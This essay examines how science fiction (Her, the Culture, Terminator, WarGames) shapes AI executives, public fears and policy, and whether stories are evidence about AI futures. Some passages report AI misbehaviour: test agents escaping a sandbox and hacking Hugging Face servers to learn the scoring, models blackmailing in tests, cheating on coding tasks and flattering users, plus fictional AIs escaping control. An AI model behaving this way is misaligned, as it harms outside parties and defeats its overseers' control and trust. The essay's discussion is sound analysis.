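Sam Altman of OpenAI has invoked *Her* (2013), a film written and directed by Spike Jonze. A lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with a woman's voice. He discovers that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. Eventually all the operating systems leave, and their owners have only one another for company. In 2023 Altman praised the film as prophetic about how people would use AI. On 13 May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation,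 he posted the single word "her".

Scarlett Johansson, who plays Samantha, then revealed that Altman had asked her to be the voice of ChatGPT and that she had refused. She complained that one of its voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied imitating her, saying it belonged to another actress chosen before Altman approached Johansson. His request comes closer to a documented decision than anything else these executives have said about fiction, because he tried to put part of the film into a product, though the request concerned only the choice of a voice. Apple had been selling phones with a talking assistant since 2011, two years before *Her* came out.

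### Why a reading list doesn't prove influence

Boucher and McAvan make a more ambitious claim about Banks, that his novels give AI executives ready-made stories to justify what their companies already want to do. They argue that the executives expect AI to bring unemployment and upheaval first, then abundance for everyone. The Culture gives them an attractive picture of the second stage. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, gives them a model for excusing the first, because its agents do wrong so that good will come of it. Boucher and McAvan don't think the executives are simply trying to make the novels come true, and they reject the idea that fiction is "strictly determinative".

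The paper's argument is plausible, and it is easier to defend than the claim that Banks caused the AI boom. But the quotations in the paper show that executives like the Culture, not that anyone used Special Circumstances to excuse putting people out of work. The evidence is also uneven. The abstract lists Altman among Banks's declared readers, but for OpenAI, the survey of executives' statements cites only commentators who connect the company's vision with the Culture.

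Boucher and McAvan also describe another way to reach the same excuse. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁸ digital lives. Ten billion living people are one part in 10⁴⁸ of that number, and Boucher and McAvan fear that anyone who adds up value this way will treat present suffering as trivial. If they are right, executives who reason like this would reach the excuse through arithmetic alone, without having read any novel.

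It is hard to show that science fiction led people to start technology companies, because liking machines can lead someone to do both. Reading science fiction and founding companies would then be correlated even if no novel had ever changed anyone's mind. Many other people read Iain M. Banks and became teachers or accountants, but journalists rarely ask them about it. And an executive who names a favourite novel usually does so after succeeding, when it is tempting to trace a career back to a book that suits it.

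Good learned a method for judging evidence like this from Alan Turing while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War. You divide the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false, and multiply your earlier odds by the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the Culture novels changed what a certain company built. Its founder would be 90 per cent likely to praise them in an interview if they did, and 60 per cent likely if he merely enjoyed them. His praise multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the chance only to about 14 per cent.

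An old memo in which the founder cites the novels when choosing between two designs might turn up in 20 per cent of cases of real influence and 1 per cent of other cases. Finding one would multiply the original odds of influence by 20 and raise the chance from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. Historians have letters from 1934 that show what Szilard was reading and whom he told about it. Companies keep most of their internal messages private, so there may be similar evidence about today's executives that outsiders haven't seen.

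### The Torment Nexus

Many critics assume that science fiction has influenced technologists and complain that it has done so in the wrong way. In 2021 the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted a joke about a novelist who invents the Torment Nexus as a warning. A technology company then proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, repeated the joke in a 2023 essay and called it worryingly accurate. He thinks technology billionaires have mistaken cautionary tales for "a road map".

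*Her* fits the joke quite well. Altman admired the way people talk to Samantha, but the film is also about a man whose closest relationship is with a product that leaves him. Stross accuses the billionaires of careless reading, but he also thinks that American science fiction carried the politics of the people who shaped it, including John W. Campbell, who bought early stories by Heinlein and Asimov. A founder who concludes from those stories that brilliant engineers should run things may therefore have understood them correctly.

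Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, argued in a 2017 essay that the founders' fears come from their own industry. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang pointed out that a machine that pursues one goal and ignores the damage behaves much like a company that pursues only growth. In his view, the founders imagine superintelligence as an unrestrained version of the business they know, and do not recognise themselves in it. He may be right about the source of the fear, but such a machine would be dangerous whatever gave people the idea.

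Banks is the hardest case for those who say that the founders should have read more carefully. He was a socialist who disliked the very rich, and critics find it odd that billionaires love his books. One reply is that readers can share an author's vision without accepting his politics. Nonbelievers admire Dante, and a capitalist can want a world without poverty or disease because Banks made it attractive, yet disagree with him about how to get there.

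The reply is less convincing for the Culture than for a novel whose politics are incidental. In the Culture, nobody owns the Minds or has to pay for what the machines make. If one company owned every Mind, the same factories could produce the same goods, but people would depend on the company to share them. An executive who rejects Banks's answer needs another explanation of why everyone would benefit.

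People can also understand a warning and still build what it warns about. Szilard took Wells's burning cities seriously enough to keep his patent secret, but still asked for American research on a chain reaction because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. The heads of AI companies can make the same argument about their rivals, and so could Heinlein's Manning. Germany never came close to making a bomb, though Szilard couldn't have known that in 1939. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender, but Truman probably never saw it.

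## Do films and novels change what the public and governments think?

Historians can follow Szilard's reading because he wrote letters about it. Most people who have seen a *Terminator* film leave no such record, so researchers have to ask them what they have watched and what they believe, then work out whether the films shaped those beliefs. This is difficult because the news, AI products and worries about their jobs may also have shaped them.

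### What people say they fear

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave and colleagues surveyed the British public online about the four hopes and four fears from their study of stories. The sample of 1,078 people was representative of the country by region and other characteristics. The 85 per cent who had heard of AI said whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they expected it to come true. The last two answers were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the table counts only the clear ones, 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

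| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
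| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Two of the hopes, a perfect artificial friend and a stronger army, worried more people than they excited. The figure for uprising is easy to misread because people were told only that AI might make computers "more powerful than us", with no mention of revolt or killing. Someone could worry about that without having heard of Skynet. Fears common in fiction are clearly common in Britain too, but this survey can't show that fiction caused them.

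Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, which may well be partly due to films. Only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title includes the term they were asked to describe, and two named *The Terminator*. British tabloids often print a picture of a Terminator beside harmless news about AI. Yet people with lower incomes and less education were less likely than others to have heard of the uprising idea (39 per cent against 47), which surprised Cave and colleagues.

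Americans' fears about AI are more mundane when they describe them in their own words. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected the fears of 330 people representative of the United States in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Lost jobs came up 144 times, uncontrollable AI 49 times and conscious AI 19 times. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports an online study in which most people were optimistic about AI and rejected extremely negative views of it. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. These results are compatible, since somebody can expect a good outcome and still want protection against a terrible one.

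### A test with killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested the influence of films more directly in a 2018 study about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using popular films to frighten people.

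Young and Carpenter describe the experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

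Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but the reminder increased opposition only among the keenest viewers. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their objections. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who dislike these weapons do so for reasons related to the weapons themselves.

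The experiment is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one. If about half of each group of 500 opposed the weapons, a gap of six percentage points between the groups could arise by chance. If the reminder raised opposition by 20 points among the keenest tenth of viewers and had no effect on anyone else, opposition in the whole group would rise by 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

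Young and Carpenter could randomly assign who received a reminder, but not who grew up watching *The Terminator*. People who already distrust military technology may choose films that portray it as dangerous, so a link between viewing and distrust would not show that the films caused the distrust. Few people have never seen such a film, which makes comparison harder. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. If the films slightly changed nearly everyone's views many years ago, comparing heavy viewers with light ones would miss most of the change.

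Other kinds of information do change opinion on autonomous weapons. Political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes a newer experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. People seem to care more about what a weapon would do than about whether its name reminds them of a film.

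### Few researchers test the films themselves

Researchers have rarely run the obvious experiment of showing some people a film about AI, showing others a different film, and comparing what they think afterwards. The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use other methods.

In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors, one group watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another watched a control film. The first group had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, and people who understood the robots better also connected them more closely with themselves. So a robot film can make robots seem more familiar, contrary to what people who blame Hollywood for public fear would expect.

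Surveys are much more common. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, linked science fiction viewing to attitudes towards AI among Americans. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, asked 151 students at one Indian university about films and AI in what they call an exploratory study. Surveys like these can't easily show whether the viewing or the attitude came first. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, draw on cultivation theory, the idea that years of similar stories shape what viewers believe about the world. If the theory is right, even a well-run experiment with a single film would miss most of the influence.

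*The As-If Machine* describes an October 2026 experiment in which a system wrote each participant a personalised story about a distant policy risk, though not about AI. The stories made the risks feel closer, but they changed attitudes less reliably. People who felt closer to the risk differed more from other participants in their views on satellites than in their views on science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage. People may have already made up their minds about science funding. If so, a film about AI probably had a better chance of changing minds in 1984 than it has now.

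Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science or engineering. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. One student had never seen *The Terminator* and still felt influenced by it. But most of the 60 thought science fiction exaggerated something true. Only two considered it highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic.

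When asked to imagine a bad future, the students cited *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Their good futures were vaguer, and often had machines doing the housework in a society much like today's. The later group, many of whom had used ChatGPT, relied less on films. The students were only a few dozen young people in one city, but their answers suggest that films more often help people imagine the future than convince them of a particular prediction.

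A direct argument can change people's estimates of the risk, at least briefly. Kestin and Soares questioned 89 people before and after an event at Harvard where Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction and Kestin raised objections. The average estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. This is weak evidence too, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. But anyone could ask a cinema audience the same questions before and after a film.

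### Two films at Camp David

A film can influence policy without changing public opinion if the right policymaker watches it. In the two best-known American cases, a president saw the film at Camp David, his country retreat.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and almost starts a nuclear war. *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, reports that the following Wednesday, at a White House meeting with advisers and members of Congress, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told Reagan a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security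 of government computers and telecommunications.

The US government was already working to protect its communications and computers before *WarGames* came out. Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Defense Department had set up a computer security centre in 1981. The department published standards for secure computers in August 1983, too soon after the film to have been prompted by it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into shared computers. Kaplan reports that the film's writers consulted Ware, so Reagan was hearing his warning through the film. Reagan asked the question that week because of the film, but he would probably have signed a similar directive sooner or later without it, because the people who drafted such policies already knew about the problem.

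*WarGames* contains a second warning, which didn't influence the directive. In the film, the military has replaced the officers who launch its missiles with a computer that can't distinguish a game from a war. The directive dealt with keeping intruders out of computers and didn't address which decisions a computer should make.

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden's view of AI rests on a remark by an aide. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies developing the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into destroying their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden hadn't been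 worried about AI before, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

Reed didn't say that the film led to the order, and the dates make it unlikely. Biden had joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened. On 21 July, nine days after it opened, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already working on an executive order. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had been alarmed by other things, such as cloned voices and fake pictures of himself and his dog. Nobody has pointed to anything in Biden's order that came from the film, whereas Reagan's question did lead to an inquiry and an answer.

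### "Skynet Day"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As news of the attack spread, AsiaOne (2026) called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July. One article isn't much evidence that the phrase has caught on, but the comparison was easy to make. The article also mentioned HAL reading the astronauts' lips in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the dinosaurs learning to open doors in *Jurassic Park*, but said the Skynet of the *Terminator* films "is not at hand".

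In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to AsiaOne, he meant the problem of machines that can decide to kill, and do so, before people have agreed on the rules. Selva used The Terminator to name a problem that his listeners would have recognised without the film.

In September 2026, after AI company insiders had issued warnings, NPR's *Cineplexity* revisited films about killer AI. The presenter Scott Detrow was amazed that the *Terminator* films now felt like real-life warnings, though he didn't think AI was close to seizing nuclear missiles. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel preferred *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust, uses it to escape, and leaves him locked in a building to die. Viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking. The attack on Hugging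 Face reminded Brumfiel of this, because nobody had told the agents to carry out their task that way.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. The agents were closer to Bostrom's calculating machine than to Skynet, since they attacked a company because doing so was useful for a task, not because they saw people as enemies.

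### The wrong fear, or no fear at all

Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. She told Scientific American, in *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, that when the institute began to talk about the risks of AI, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the films lead people to imagine a machine that has a soul and schemes, when real systems have no malice. People who expect danger from a hostile robot may trust a polite program with no body, even one as dangerous as HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

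Jo Lindsay Walton, like Javorsky, thinks the usual stories distract people, but the two disagree about what people should be looking at. Walton argues in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that stories of AI uprisings make it harder to describe the harms AI already does. These include surveillance, automated decisions used in systems of oppression, and damage to the climate, and they fall most heavily on people who are already badly off. Walton's analogy is a town where massacres happen every day and popular stories encourage sympathy for the murderers' weapons.

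The public's answers support them only in part. Many people in Britain do confuse AI with robots. But films have not displaced ordinary worries. Americans mention uncontrollable AI slightly less often than misinformation and about a third as often as jobs.

Another complaint is that the films make people worry too little. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like a film. The students they interviewed often accepted that something like the worst scenarios might happen, but placed it 100 to 200 years away, when they would not have to deal with it. A few found the films so gloomy that they reacted by becoming more hopeful about AI. A vivid story can therefore do harm both by frightening one viewer and by persuading another that the subject is silly. The evidence for the second effect is weaker, because it comes from a small number of interviews with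 people who were not deciding whether to act on a warning.

Other people think the films taught the public something basically correct. *Terminator 2* is about people who trust a weapons system and then can't switch it off, which is close to what worries Omohundro and Russell. James Cameron, who directed the first two films, said in 2023 that he thought turning AI into a weapon was the biggest danger, because people would have no way to de-escalate. *4 films that show how humans can fortify* (Anandarajan and Simmers, 2025) also treats films as useful lessons, and takes from *Blade Runner* the point that fairness matters as well as efficiency.

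This defence is strong for voters but weak for engineers. A voter who learns from *Terminator 2* that people, not machines, should decide whether to launch missiles has learned something useful, even if she is wrong about why Skynet attacks. An engineer who tests an AI system needs to know what a dangerous one would look like, and the films are a poor guide to that because they make the danger so easy to see.

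### Hopeful stories to order

The Future of Life Institute has responded by asking for different stories. Javorsky argues that people can't steer towards a good future they have never imagined. The institute's worldbuilding competition asked teams to describe a plausible, positive world in 2045. In one entry, a central AI shares out goods fairly, and in another, people belong to digital nations with no territory. The institute also set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society and other partners. The contest gives prizes for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The institute was also preparing a free worldbuilding course.

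These programmes address a gap that Vicsek and Pinter found in their interviews, where one student said that without positive utopias to aim for, people would just keep adapting to whatever technology arrived. In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 62 per cent of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one said the technology was "out of the bottle now". Cave and colleagues proposed studying whether stories that give the audience an active part could change this.

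There is little evidence so far that the commissioned stories have changed anyone's mind. Scientific American describes the prizes and the winning plots but reports no measurements of what readers or viewers thought afterwards. Vicsek and Pinter welcome the competition but cite no effect. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. In one such exercise, AI experts produced a detailed picture of AI that served justice, nature and well-being. But Vicsek and Pinter warn that such visions will have an effect only if they reach people outside the expert meetings. The competition entries also have to find a wider audience, whereas *The Terminator* has been reaching new viewers for four decades.

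The institute could test its stories fairly cheaply. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes two experiments in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. They wanted to find out whether science fiction makes people identify more with humanity as a whole by inspiring awe. The same design could compare a hopeful story about AI with a frightening one, and questioning the readers again some months later would show whether any difference lasted.

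A hopeful story also has to hold an audience. One of the students in Budapest said that films need conflict because people have to want to watch them. The script that won the first Blue Sky contest begins with a murder, though it is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

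## Is a story evidence about the future?

A story's appeal to an audience doesn't show that its events are likely to happen, but Yudkowsky thinks people often confuse the two. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he recalls that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply was about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People knew that the films weren't prophecies, but they would ask whether a very smart AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had really happened somewhere. He calls this treatment of invented events as observations "generalization from fictional evidence".

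Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a story as evidence. Somebody had cited Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* to show that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to raise intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in the book, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that there was no fact about Tunç to get right, because Vinge had simply decided to write him that way.

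### The case against

Yudkowsky's argument rests on three premises:

1. Writers choose events that make a good story, whether or not those events are likely.
2. A story has to be definite where an honest forecaster would be uncertain.
3. Readers who start from a story don't move far enough away from it, even when they know that someone made it up.

If all three are true, people who think about the future through stories will expect it to resemble stories more than it will.

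Bostrom asks when you last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to take its place. He thinks this may be much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off robot soldiers, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Even Adams, who demolishes the Earth early in his first novel, has to rescue Arthur Dent to have a story to tell. If films and novels shape what feels realistic, people will overrate dramatic futures and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched, which Bostrom calls good-story bias. He thinks correcting for it might raise our estimate of the total probability of existential catastrophe while shifting it away from robot wars. But he introduces the bias as a supposition, and he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

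Writers face pressures besides the need to entertain. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, points out that a machine with a body is easier to film, so robots get attention that algorithms and networks don't. The most popular stories also crowd out works by marginalised writers. A novelist rarely suffers for a bad forecast, because readers and critics judge the book on other grounds.

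Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with a parody whose hero enters an alien spacecraft and is carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. An author can leave a character ignorant but still has to decide what happens in the story, including which object the hero carries. The problem is worst with a superintelligence, whose actions Vinge thought no author could foresee.

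For the third premise, Yudkowsky relies on research into anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. His 2006 draft chapter on cognitive biases describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either a low or a high number. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, although everyone had watched the wheel spin. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

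The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is his inference that a two-hour film must distort judgement far more than a single number does. A film gives viewers no number, whereas the wheel in the anchoring experiment gives people one on the same scale as their answer. Yudkowsky also cites research on priming. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many of the best-known priming experiments, though anchoring has held up well. When Young and Carpenter reminded Americans of films about killer robots, the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

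Yudkowsky is more convincing when he says that stories limit the questions people ask. A journalist who asks whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* has already left out nearly everything it could be. Yudkowsky explains this in bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one possibility from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four are left, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to find the few worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has let a scriptwriter choose what to consider, instead of using evidence to narrow the possibilities.

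### Why detail misleads

Every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true. To use invented numbers, if a story has five events and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent.

| Event added to the story | Chance that everything so far happens |
|---|---|
| A company lets an AI manage its computers | 80% |
| The AI finds a flaw in the company's security | 64% |
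| It copies itself to machines outside | 51% |
| The copies earn money online | 41% |
| They hire people to build them a laboratory | 33% |

Each step in the story looks very likely, but the odds are two to one that at least one will not happen. Yet every line makes the story more vivid, and by the end a reader can picture the laboratory.

Professionals make this mistake too. At an international congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although relations are suspended whenever both events happen. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* cites a 1981 experiment in which 68 per cent of people made a similar mistake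 about Ronald Reagan's policies.

The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Yudkowsky, called this kind of example ridiculous, because plausible doesn't mean probable. Perhaps people were only choosing the version that made more sense as a story. Tversky and Kahneman had already run a similar test with money at stake, offering students $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65 per cent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over the same sequence without the first green. The longer sequence was the worse bet, since it can't turn up without the shorter one, but they chose it because it looked more typical of a mostly green die.

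The catastrophe at the end of a story may still be likely, because the calculation in the table covers only one route to it and there may be others. If seven independent disasters each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, and people tend to underestimate combined chances like this. A storyteller can follow only one route at a time, so even an accurate story gives a poor idea of the total chance of catastrophe.

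Hopeful stories have the same weakness. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who isn't worried about a war fought with microscopic machines. This person expects a United Nations commission to develop the technology first, keep it from spreading until there is a defence, and build a defence that stops every attack for ever. The reassurance holds only if all three things happen.

### What a story can still do

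People use stories to show that a sequence of events is coherent, to suggest a mechanism nobody had considered, and to estimate how likely something is. Most of Yudkowsky's objections concern the estimates.

A single coherent story can refute the claim that something is impossible in principle. Williamson's humanoids always obey an order to guard people from harm, and they take away nearly everything people enjoy. Readers can check each step, so the story is a counterexample to the claim that a machine obeying such an order must be safe. It doesn't matter that Williamson wanted to sell a story or that real humanoids are improbable, because the claim is about what the order implies. But this works only if the events follow from one another. The film in which Skynet sends a killer into the past doesn't show that time travel is possible, because it assumes so from the start.

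A story can also suggest a mechanism that turns out to work. In John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a program copies itself from machine to machine through a computer network. Two researchers at Xerox, John Shoch and Jon Hupp, later wrote programs that spread across idle computers and named them worms after Brunner's. Engineers could test the idea and ignore the rest of the novel. Good-story bias means writers will miss the dull mechanisms, but the ones they do think of can still work. Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that borrowed ideas stop people from having their own, which is a good reason to think about a problem before looking for a novel about it.

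Stories are very weak evidence about probability. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that writers would produce many stories about machine uprisings if the danger were real, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not, because such stories sell either way. By Good's method of weighing evidence, the stories then multiply the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.9, which would raise a 10 per cent estimate to about 10.5 per cent. Vinge's considered opinion would be stronger evidence, since he taught computer science, but a reader can't easily recover it from what happens to his character Tunç. Listing successful predictions, such as Brunner's worm, doesn't help unless someone also counts the failed ones, such as starship pilots who navigate by slide rule.

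Avin notes that experts' predictions about AI have also tended to fare poorly, partly because each expert sees only part of the subject and because trends change abruptly. This is a reason to be wary of any detailed account of the future, including forecasts, though not a reason to trust novelists more.

### Thought experiments and scenarios

Grba accepts that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments, but argues that it can't supply valid foresight because it is drama made for popular consumption. Philosophers use thought experiments to find out what follows from an idea, or what people would think of a case, and neither depends on how often such a case occurs. Philosophers also leave out as many details as they can. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended varying each detail of a thought experiment to see whether the result changes. A novel has thousands of details,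 so a reader who recoils from the paradise in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* can't tell whether immortality is to blame or only Caroline's way of living with it. On the other hand, the novel follows her for centuries, while most thought experiments stop as soon as somebody has made a choice.

The border between argument and story isn't sharp. In an appendix to his paper on existential risk, Bostrom sets out an eleven-step argument that he calls "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments". Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so they might evolve very fast. Those that put any resources into hobbies would lose ground to those that put everything into growth. Unless one authority could favour the hobbyists everywhere, much of what people value might die out. The argument has no characters, so its steps are easier to inspect than a novel's, but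 the probabilities of its predictions still multiply, like those of the events in the table.

A single story describes only one possible future, so scenario planners write several. In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Shell, among them Pierre Wack, described different futures for the oil market, including one in which prices rose sharply, and asked managers how the company would cope. The planners wanted to know whether the company's plans would survive each future, so they didn't need to predict which one would happen. Prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Preparing for one vivid story can leave a government worse off than preparing for no particular story. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, at the expense of emergency services that would help in any disaster.

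Avin thinks role-playing exercises are especially promising, provided they are realistic and draw on data. In these exercises, several people play governments or companies and react to one another, so no single author picks the ending.

### A story with dates

*AI 2027* (2025) combines these methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through dated episodes. By March 2027 the company's AI systems program better than its best engineers, and they speed up the research that produces their successors. One of these successors is misaligned. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, OpenBrain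 slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

The title suggests more confidence than Kokotajlo and his co-authors had. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely, just as seven is the most likely total on two dice but has only a one in six chance of coming up.

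Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but progress on the measurable ones had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, coding agents in the story solved 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, while the best real ones managed about 75 per cent. The story's programming breakthrough comes in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If everything continued at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

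This is much more accountability than fiction usually has. *Terminator 2* also gave a date for its war, and nobody thought less of the film when the day passed. But the forecasters graded their own predictions, and only those from the opening of the story. A year of test scores shows how well they can extend a trend, but it is little evidence about whether an AI will acquire goals of its own and hide them, which the deadly ending depends on. Readers who find the early episodes accurate may well trust the ending more than they should.

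### Sable and its critics

Eighteen years after his warning about fictional evidence, Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but not the route to it, much as people could be sure that Deep Blue would beat them at chess without knowing its moves.

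In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using parables in place of evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that their own critics expect this work to destroy the world. They examine the book's chapter arguing that training will give AI systems preferences alien to ours. The chapter contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two creatures watching the Earth and more than 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, but in their view almost no research on real systems. They also object to a comparison with dragons, meant to show that slow progress wouldn't make AI safer, because dragons don't exist and nobody knows whether raising them slowly would help.

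The book's online supplement lists real misbehaviour by AI models, such as resorting to blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, so it is evidence against AIs having alien motives. They add that companies have made AI models much more controllable by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them. They also argue that a theory that predicts nothing until a superintelligence arrives is closer to theology than to science.

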